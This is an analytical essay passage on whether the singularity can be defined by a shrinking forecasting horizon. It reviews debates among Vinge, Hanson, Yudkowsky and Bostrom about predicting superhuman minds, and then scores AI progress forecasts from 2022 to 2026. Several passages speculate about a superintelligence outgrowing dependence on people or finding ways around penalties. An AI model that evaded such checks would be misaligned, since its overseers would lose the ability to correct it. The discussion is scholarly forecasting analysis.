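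They add that not everything would speed up, since people would still think and learn at their usual speed and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. In their alternative thought experiment, the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The difference in speeds is a problem for my simple formula, which assumes that all change has one pace, and it means that forecasting horizons would shrink unevenly. Barring a catastrophe, forecasters could still predict how many twenty-year-olds a country will have in ten years, because those people are already alive, but they might not be able to predict what work any of them will do.

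The illustration also holds S fixed, an assumption Lorrey disputed. If better forecasting tools raised S from 10 to 50 while the pace rose tenfold, the horizon would fall only to five years. If S also rose tenfold, the horizon would not fall. Judging how well people and AI systems forecast AI progress in practice requires checking their past forecasts.

### Shorter horizons without an explosion, and the reverse

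A definition should include the cases it is meant for and exclude the others. The horizon definition has trouble with both.

Wars and market crashes shorten forecasting horizons without making anything more intelligent. In early 2022, forecasts of Ukraine's grain exports became useless within weeks. A bank that plans three years ahead in a calm market may struggle to plan three months ahead in a panic. A government could shorten the horizon by no longer publishing economic statistics. Horizons usually recover after such shocks, so the definition could require a lasting fall. But a long period of instability would also meet that requirement, and nobody living through one could tell how long it would last.

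Damien Sullivan gave a stranger example in a mailing-list discussion with Finney and colleagues. If the singularity just means that a science-fiction writer can't imagine stories past a certain level of progress, then people who merged their separate minds into a pool of shared thinking abilities would qualify, Sullivan wrote, even if an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. Intelligence could also grow just as modestly.

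An intelligence explosion might instead follow a known curve. Moore's law shows that some feedback is compatible with good forecasts. People predicted transistor counts decades ahead, partly because the industry planned around the prediction. A stronger feedback loop could stay forecastable if its exponent were known and stable, or if governments held companies to an agreed schedule.

How forecastable AI progress stays depends on what people try to forecast. In one example of the growth equation, the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes 12 months, the exponent is 1.3, and a thousandfold gain takes 56 months. A forecaster who thought the exponent was 1.25 would expect that gain after 62 months, and one who thought it was 1.35 would expect it after 51. Both would be right to within about half a year. But if they had to forecast how much AI would have improved by month 56, the first would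 say about 220-fold and the second would say that the curve had already reached infinity.

So in the same runaway, people can forecast far ahead when AI will reach a given level, but only a short way ahead what its level will be on a given date. They may be able to forecast what very capable systems will do even less far ahead, depending on how much they can work out about minds smarter than their own.

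The definition could be repaired by requiring that the horizon shrink *because* intelligence is rising. This excludes wars and crashes, but someone then has to show that rising intelligence, and not politics or a recession, made the forecasts fail. METR had great difficulty attributing a doubling in the pace of one company's research, and attributing the failure of forecasts about a whole society would be harder. The repaired definition still doesn't require self-improving AI, but it would exclude a feedback process that stayed forecastable, even though such a process is an intelligence explosion by Good's standard.

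### Whose horizon counts

In 1997 Dan Clemmensen, a member of the same mailing list, defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that this makes the event depend on who is observing and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if change accelerated immensely, computing power exploded and feedback ran in short cycles. He preferred to use "singularity" for those developments, whether or not anyone could predict where they would lead, and suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon". He hoped the new name would also make it harder to use the concept as an excuse for not thinking about the future.

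Naming the forecaster partly answers the objection that a definition relative to forecasters is arbitrary. Anyone can check whether a given panel's forecasts beat a given baseline, just as anyone can check how far away a particular person can read a particular sign.

But people have different horizons, so this answer does not identify a single event. Imagine a researcher at an AI company who has seen its unreleased models and can forecast twenty years ahead at today's pace of change, and a member of the public who can forecast five. If change came ten times faster, the researcher's horizon would be two years and the other person's would be six months. If an explosion begins when the horizon falls below one year, it would have begun for the member of the public but not for the researcher. Using the best available forecaster would give a single answer, but that forecaster may soon be an AI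 system. The horizon used in the definition could then lengthen while every person's shortened.

Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that a thesis needs an internal structure of argument, and complained that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. His example was the definition of the singularity as the inflexion point, when technology develops fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it.

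He didn't aim this at Vinge, whose conclusion about unpredictability rests on a premise about smarter minds. The horizon definition drops that premise to avoid depending on any mechanism, so it doesn't explain why forecasts should fail sooner each year or give a reason to expect the trend to continue. The growth definition does both. Chalmers ranks the meanings similarly. He calls rapid change with unpredictable consequences a "loose sense" of "singularity" and reserves the core sense for Good's recursive process.

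The definition does have practical consequences, however, because a planner needs to know whether the horizon is longer than the time it takes to respond. Suppose a government needs three years to write, pass and enforce a rule about AI. With a ten-year horizon, its officials can foresee the conditions in which the rule will apply, but with a one-year horizon they can't, and they would do better with rules that adjust automatically or with powers to act quickly. This is true whether a feedback loop, a lucky breakthrough or a larger supply of chips shortened the horizon.

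MacAskill and Moorhouse show that a short forecasting horizon need not stop people from preparing. They expect human decision-making to struggle to keep up, but they list problems that compressing a century of progress would probably raise, including new weapons, governments that no longer need loyal soldiers, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. They don't say which will come first or in what year. People may be able to foresee the kinds of problems much further ahead than the dates, and some preparations, such as agreements to share power, have to be made before the explosion begins.

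Because the definition does not specify a mechanism, it is also easier to test in one respect. A research group could ask the same panel the same kinds of questions every six months, with lead times from one month to five years, and see at which lead time the panel stops beating the baseline. The group would not need a company's private data or a theory of who was doing the improving. The test would be slow at first, since a five-year forecast takes five years to score, but it would speed up if horizons were getting shorter. The lack of a scale for intelligence would still cause a problem, because the researchers would have to decide which questions mattered. For example, a panel asked about AI products might lose its foresight while one asked about birth rates kept it.

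### Automated research and an unforecastable future

Many people who talk about horizons today also accept the growth story, and treat the loss of foresight as its result. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement, meaning that a leading model could train its own successor. He put it at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028. He wrote that if this happens, we will cross into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", and he called the essay's last section "Staring into the black hole".

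Clark reaches the first half of this by ordinary forecasting, extending trends in coding, in reproducing published research and in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He argues that most AI research is patient engineering rather than flashes of insight, so AI could automate it without being very creative. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will take it as a sign of some fundamental deficiency in the current approach.

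The second half is much less definite. Clark doesn't say which questions become nearly impossible, or for whom, and he makes several forecasts about the period himself. He expects companies with many computers and few employees, businesses run by AI that trade with one another, and delays wherever fast digital work has to wait for slow physical work, such as drug trials. He also writes that he doesn't know how to make sense of the prospect and will spend most of 2026 working through what it implies. To that extent, the horizon he describes is his own as of May 2026 and could change as he thinks further.

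Automation wouldn't by itself make the forecasting horizon short. Clark allows that uncreative AI systems would advance the field more slowly than inventive ones. If a fully automated laboratory only doubled the overall pace of change, forecasters in the illustration could still see five years ahead. The pace would have to rise about a hundredfold before they could see only a few weeks ahead. Whether automated research could do that depends on its returns and on how short its cycles can become.

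## What can be predicted about minds smarter than ours

The faster things change, the less far ahead people can forecast. Vinge's school also argues that even if a superintelligence took a century to arrive and then worked slowly, people could not foresee what it would do, because predicting its actions would require a mind as good as its own.

### Predicting the win without the moves

In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky makes this argument using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weak player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, that player could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Weak players can't play that well, so they can't predict its moves. Applied to a superintelligence acting in the world, the argument seems to imply that nobody can predict anything after one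 arrives.

Vinge came to the idea through a problem in writing fiction. He wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. He did try something similar, and Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell had a point, because a novelist has to come up with the character's ideas to put them in the story, whereas a forecaster can often make predictions about a smarter mind without knowing its ideas.

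The argument is nearly right about the moves themselves. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue by working through its calculations on paper. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky.) In principle a person could, but they couldn't predict all of its moves in time for the predictions to be useful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of its search.

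We can predict the result a smarter mind will reach without predicting its actions, as Yudkowsky argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it implies that Kasparov will win if the two play each other. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns. The visitor can still confidently predict that they will arrive if they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

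*Vingean uncertainty* is the state of mind in which people become less sure of a program's actions, but surer of the outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue chooses at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for any one turn are the same for both programs, but you expect to beat only RandomBlue. Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 10% to moves that look like serious blunders. RandomBlue will play one about every ten turns, and has a 1.5% chance of avoiding them for 40 turns. If Deep Blue plays one, the move is probably good for a reason you missed.

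Some readers objected that mindless things can also reach predictable outcomes through unpredictable steps. Nobody can predict every bounce of a pinball, but it ends up in the hole at the bottom. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about coins, since single tosses are unpredictable but about half of a large number will come up heads. These cases differ from Deep Blue's because you can calculate the expected number of heads from the probabilities for each toss, whereas the probabilities you gave Deep Blue's moves would lead you to expect it to lose.

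Another reader's example, a thermostat, is a closer match. It keeps a room at 20°C, though nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. Like the driver, it adjusts what it does until it gets a certain result. This kind of prediction therefore requires knowing the setting, but not a theory of intelligence.

The rules of chess define a win and limit what a program can do. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no such limit, and people might not know its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial substitute for knowing the goal. If we found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, we could tell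 that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, many different goals require energy and materials, so people could guess that a superintelligence would want them, but not what it would do with them.

### Whether people could understand a superhuman mind

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson replied that a mind's ability to understand another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds, not on how the two rank on a single scale of intelligence. Goldfish can't think abstractly, but people can, and they have several sciences of mind to draw on. The best account of some future mind might need concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or follow an explanation. He added that groups already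 understand and run systems too complex for any one person. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than stopping at a fixed point.

Damien Sullivan used the theory of computation to argue that a superintelligence couldn't do anything beyond human reach. According to the Church–Turing thesis, one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If a superintelligence is a program, a person with enough paper and time could carry it out too. Hanson (1998) agreed with this conclusion in *Incomprehensible Minds*, writing that if a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, our sciences of mind would have failed terribly.

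Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered Sullivan that carrying out a program isn't the same as understanding it. A dog could learn to push a program's symbols around without understanding any of it. He imagined a process that no machine with fewer than 10^18 states could reproduce. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, so a person could follow the process piece by piece but never understand how the whole behaves. Even a short program might be too complex for us to understand if its parts interacted on enough levels.

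This refutes Sullivan's argument but not Hanson's, because Hanson claimed only that people could grasp the general nature of such a mind. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves but could not foresee them. Yudkowsky also thought that a superintelligence's observable behavior might follow a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that most of what people know about society concerns arrangements that could have turned out differently, and a superintelligence able to rebuild everything from nothing might have no reason to keep them. In a post from July of that year, Hanson had written that the best experts in banking already know things that would help to forecast banking after the singularity. That is plausible if there are still banks. If there aren't, some of the experts' knowledge might still apply, such as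 why lenders worry about borrowers who know more than the lenders do, but their knowledge of existing banks would be useless.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned toward the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He now imagined a being whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's, but whose extraordinarily good intuition drew on a vast amount of unconscious processing. People might find such a being easy to talk to and still be unable to predict it, since it might not be able to explain its own best ideas.

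Hanson concluded in *Singularity* that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that their real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can't picture, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. But according to Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge opened a later talk by saying that he still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome, and that the other side of it was unknowable.

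### Ants, experts and probabilities

By September 1998 the participants in the debate had compared people to goldfish, chimpanzees, dogs and bacteria. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Hanson that the debate was either about the dynamics of a specific AI, which people could argue about usefully, or about "battling analogies", which they couldn't resolve.

Hal Finney asked what insects would need to know about people, as an analogy for what we could know about superhuman minds. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and the fair test is whether that model works for people at the level of detail insects need. Butterflies flee from large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Lice, fleas and roaches have lived off people for thousands of years without knowing what a city is. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman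 minds, just as ants can about us, without coming close to understanding how they think.

But natural selection gave insects these instincts over a very long time, by killing most of those with worse ones. The instincts also fail when people do something new. Moths circle electric lamps, and the Rocky Mountain locust, which once formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, died out around 1902, probably because farmers had plowed up the land where it bred. So Finney's analogy is most reassuring about superhuman minds that behave in familiar ways, because people would have had no time to adapt to the ones that didn't.

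Dan Clemmensen took the opposite view, that nobody can assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do unless physics forbids it. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen said that for black holes he could consult the literature or an expert. Hanson then offered one of his own papers, which derived mathematical predictions about an important aspect of behavior after the singularity. Clemmensen found it well reasoned, though based on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the superintelligence's structure and motives.

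That is a fair criticism of any single forecast, but it doesn't make forecasting impossible. Hanson's predictions were conditional, and a conditional forecast is useful to anyone who can judge how likely the condition is. It is also possible to be confident about where actions lead without knowing which actions to expect. A beginner who knows nothing about Deep Blue can make a perfectly calibrated forecast by giving each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, and still be almost certain to lose. This case easily meets Nielsen's standard for prediction, which is that some outcomes are more likely than others.

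Another member of the mailing list argued that even if some current forecasts about superintelligence are good, we may not be able to pick them out. Most old predictions now look ludicrous and a few were roughly right, but people at the time couldn't tell which was which.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

Forecasts of what a superintelligence *can't* do avoid much of this problem, because they don't depend on its motives. Nielsen used relativity as an example. Anyone who could signal faster than light could send messages into their own past, so physicists have strong reasons to think nobody ever will. If they are right, no mind on Earth, however intelligent, could learn of an event on Mars in less than about three minutes.

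People can discover such limits long before anyone builds the machines they apply to. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even a complete theory of physics would leave many limits for people to work out.

Some limits come from mathematics. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit, given a short description of it. A few hundred bits can describe a circuit with more parts than the observable universe has atoms. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen says the same of quantum computers, though the standard proof doesn't cover them. A superintelligence can't overturn a proof, but it might overturn a widely held belief that a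 problem is hard, so the difference matters to forecasters.

Chaos also limits what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks, so no mind can predict the ball's path any further. A superintelligence could still play pinball very well by watching the ball and correcting its course with the flippers. Chaos therefore limits a superintelligence's ability to predict events much more than its ability to control them.

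Vinge conceded some of this. He recalled suggesting that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would still be unattainable, but insisted that extreme successes were possible. Nielsen admitted that the limits he could prove were arguably not the interesting ones. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

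### Forecasting from a superintelligence's values

Bostrom thought people might be able to predict even those institutions. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. It will then have the technology to make the world fit those values. Knowing which values the most influential people hold when they build it could therefore be enough to predict where the world ends up, and Bostrom expected a fairly small number of candidate values. Each one defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. Once events start moving toward an attractor, they continue until they reach it. He called this the *track hypothesis*.

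This prediction is like the one about Kasparov, but on a cosmic scale, and Bostrom recognized that it would be just as vague. Even if people knew that a superintelligence would maximize pleasure, they might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would do so, or imagine what it would be like to live there. He was more confident that, as a step toward its goal, a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

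The track hypothesis requires people to know the superintelligence's values. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of candidate values is no longer short, because it has to include values that nobody chose. He thought a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to fill the universe with park benches was implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. But someone might build it by accident, and a survey of influential people would not reveal that in advance.

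The values also have to last. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental ones. There is good reason to expect this, since a mind would judge any change to its values by the values it has now, and so would usually want to keep them. Yudkowsky disagreed in 1998. He thought that intelligent minds would drop arbitrary goals in favor of ones they could justify, and gave an 85% chance that this was certain above some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that people could design. If so, knowing the creators' values would help little in predicting the final outcome. But his argument assumes that moral questions have true answers which any sufficiently intelligent mind would adopt as goals, and he didn't establish that. By 2008 he was working on "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", which makes sense only if designers can choose goals that last.

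A superintelligence's lasting values make little difference to the world if it can't act on them. Max More, another commentator in the exchange, expected that it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would work mostly at their pace. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought superhuman minds would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get anything physical done. Vinge replied that such minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. If More and Benford are right, people's aims would also shape the outcome, at least until the superintelligence no longer depended on people.

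Competition between superintelligences could make the outcome harder to predict even if people knew all their values. Kasparov can be expected to beat Mr. G because he is a much better player, but when two players are equally strong, knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict the winner. Two superintelligences with opposed values might fight, make a deal or divide up resources, and the world might end up in a state that neither would have chosen. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, but if there were, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior.

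The track hypothesis therefore requires known values, stable values, enough power and no equal rivals. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 41%. Bostrom's argument is better suited to listing possible futures than to predicting which one will happen.

### Incentives, inventions and timing

The economic reasoning that Bostrom had in mind requires less knowledge of an agent's values. If electricity costs half as much at night, an AI will tend to leave work that can wait until then, whether it is designing medicines or weapons. The forecast fails if the AI doesn't pay for its electricity or has built its own power station. People can often predict the direction of a capable agent's response to a price or penalty, but not its form, and a penalty has no effect on an agent that has found a way around it.

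The Deep Blue argument applies fully to methods, and inventions are hard to predict for the same reason. Anyone who could describe a future invention in working detail would already have invented it. This is true of human inventions too, but a superintelligence would make prediction harder by inventing more things, including some that people might never have found.

People may be able to understand a superhuman idea once they see it. David Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, notes that people can follow the games of the chess program AlphaZero even though its style seems alien. He is less sure about move 37 in one of AlphaGo's 2016 games of Go against Lee Sedol, which might be beyond human understanding or might just belong to a style that people can learn. He suggests that superhuman ability may stay comprehensible in some fields but grow until nobody can follow it in others. The difference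 matters less to a forecaster than to a student of the game, because professional commentators didn't see move 37 coming, whether or not people can learn to understand it.

Timing is uncertain for a separate reason. A beginner can be almost sure of losing to Deep Blue without knowing whether the game will last 25 moves or 60. Similarly, knowing a superintelligence's goals and capabilities may let us predict what it will eventually achieve, but not how many obstacles it will meet first.

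A superintelligence need not have improved itself to be hard to predict. IBM engineers designed Deep Blue but could not predict its moves, and this had nothing to do with a feedback loop. A superintelligence that came from one human breakthrough, or from a much larger supply of chips, would be just as hard to predict. But if a labour explosion only multiplied AI researchers of ordinary human ability, no individual researcher would be hard to predict in this way, however quickly the world changed as a result.

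Self-improvement makes it harder to predict an AI's behavior from its values, because the values have to survive every new generation. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, they survive 20 generations 82% of the time. If the chance is 95%, they survive only 36% of the time. Arbital points out that an AI that builds a smarter successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it needs a more abstract reason to trust the design. An AI that found no such reason might decide not to build a successor. This would be a case of what Chalmers calls disinclination, which could stop an intelligence explosion.

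## How well AI progress can be forecast

People can check forecasts of AI progress every few months, but they can't check a forecast about a superintelligence until one exists. How accurate forecasts of AI progress can be depends partly on how strongly that progress contributes to further progress.

### How dates depend on the returns exponent

In the growth equation, each doubling of AI's capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns exponent. If r is above 1 and the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take

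1 / (1 − 2^(1−r)) years

and capability then becomes infinite. The table shows how far this date moves if a forecaster's value of r is off by 0.05.

| Forecaster's r | Years until infinity | If r is really 0.05 lower | If r is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | 29.4 |
| 1.05 | 29.4 | never | 14.9 |
| 1.1 | 14.9 | 29.4 | 10.1 |
| 1.2 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

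When r is 1.3, the error moves the date of the singularity by about a year at most. When r is 1.1, it can postpone the date by more than 14 years, and at 1.05 it can remove the singularity altogether. A rough value of r is good enough far from the threshold, but close to it, a forecaster with an equally rough value may not know whether the doublings are getting faster or slower.

The exponent also has to hold at levels of capability that nobody has observed. Ord calculates when the curve reaches infinity by adding up the time growth spends at every level, including those still to come. If r is 1.3, seven-eighths of the wait comes before AI has improved a thousandfold, but if r is 1.05, only 29% does, so the date depends mostly on how the loop behaves after that. A lasting change in the exponent could affect whether the curve reaches infinity at all, though Ord notes that small random deviations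 usually don't.

Existing estimates are far too imprecise to give a date. Davidson and Houlden's range for the returns ratio, 0.4 to 3.6, corresponds to an exponent between about 0.55 and 1.22 if their other parameters are held at their central values. If the first doubling takes one year, capability becomes infinite after about seven years at the top of that exponent range, but never in the lower part.

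Good forecasts for the next few years may still be possible even though we don't know the long-run future. The next table shows how many times better AI becomes if the first doubling takes a year and r is just below, at or just above the threshold.

| r | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 26 | 420 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 1.05 | 42 | 4,100 | 8.5 billion |

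A forecaster who assumes that r is 1 when it is 1.05 will be off by a factor of 1.3 after five years, 4 after ten and about 8,000 after twenty. Noisy data could easily hide the difference between the three curves in the first five years, even though one is slowing down and another is heading for infinity.

### Why steady growth is easier to predict

The Accelerating Change school's version of the singularity, smooth exponential change, is the easiest to predict. An exponential curve has a single growth rate, which can be checked against every past doubling. If the doubling time is 13 months and a forecaster thinks it is 12, the forecast time to every later milestone will be about 8% too short.

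Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses a curve of this kind in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. He estimates that AI already doubles the speed of coding, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain must double 4.2 times, which takes about 21 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's speed-up. Starting from that figure makes the current gain 25 times smaller but the predicted date only 23 months later. When growth is exponential, even a very large error about the present level shifts the date only moderately.

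Such trends need an explanation before anyone can trust them. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well because the efforts of many engineers average out, and the paper's best example is Moore's law. Insight is much harder to predict. As an example, they take the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and ask how anyone could estimate how long it would take to solve.

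Most gains in AI efficiency have come from many small changes, so AI progress looks mostly incremental. But the growth rate stays constant only while the inputs to research grow steadily. As AI takes over more of the research, a forecaster has to predict how the growth rate itself will change, and past doublings in efficiency are less useful for predicting that.

### What would show a shrinking horizon

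A fair test of whether the forecasting horizon is shrinking requires forecasts on the same kind of question from several years, scored separately at each lead time against the same baseline. Bad forecasts alone don't show that the horizon is shrinking, since people may always have forecast badly.

No study has tested the claim in this way. The annual State of AI Report has some of the necessary data, since it has made predictions for the following twelve months since 2018 and has graded 69 of them. A falling success rate would match what the horizon definition predicts. But the report grades its own predictions and chooses new questions every year, so a fall could also mean that the predictions had become bolder. Some of its typical mistakes, such as picking the right trend but the wrong company, also have little to do with lead time.

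Together, a tournament that began in 2022 and an expert panel that began in 2025 could eventually provide a better test. For now, the evidence consists of forecasts by different people about different things.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

The early record is poor. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

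If people in every decade predict human-level AI in "about twenty years", the predicted date moves away as fast as time passes. Such predictions can't show that the forecasting horizon shrank, because people could hardly forecast human-level AI to begin with. Armstrong and Sotala attribute this failure mainly to a lack of feedback. Experts do well at tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI never had that feedback.

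In her 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra projected the growth of computing power, adjusted it for better algorithms, and compared it with five guesses about how much AGI would need. Her forecast for AGI centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of her premises held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late.

A forecast based on how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast that compute grows is sensitive to the growth rate. If AGI needed a trillion times more effective compute, it would be 12 years away with tenfold growth a year and 25 years away with threefold growth. Calling a forecast "twenty years too late" compares it with newer forecasts, not with an outcome, since there is no agreed date for AGI's arrival.

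Recent forecasts still put AGI about as far in the future as older ones did. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050, 24 years ahead, if it comes this century. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047. But the definition of AGI was demanding. AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel had to agree that it did.

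### The 2022 tournament

People who forecast test scores get feedback that earlier forecasters lacked. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

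AI progressed faster than almost all the participants expected. Superforecasters had given the outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes a year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000.

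Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". By definition, then, their forecasting horizon on these questions was shorter than the two or three years the questions covered. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat "nothing will change", but not that it beat "the current trend will continue".

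The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the mix of questions favored the simple rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests alone, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. So we can't use the overall result to judge how far ahead people could forecast AI progress.

### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned experts, superforecasters and the public since the summer of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a member of the panel, compared many people's forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then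 reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades that scenario and reports some results from a public forecasting survey.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
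| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*, April 2025) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (public survey, 2025) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

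The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also far too low. Todd expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. It reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

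Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

He attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. If a score had risen from 2% to 4%, he expected progress at the same pace to raise a score of 10% to 12%, when 20% was a better guess. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. This is his own assessment, but it suggests that some of the errors were avoidable.

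The LEAP forecast in the last row of the table was nearly reached within three weeks. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

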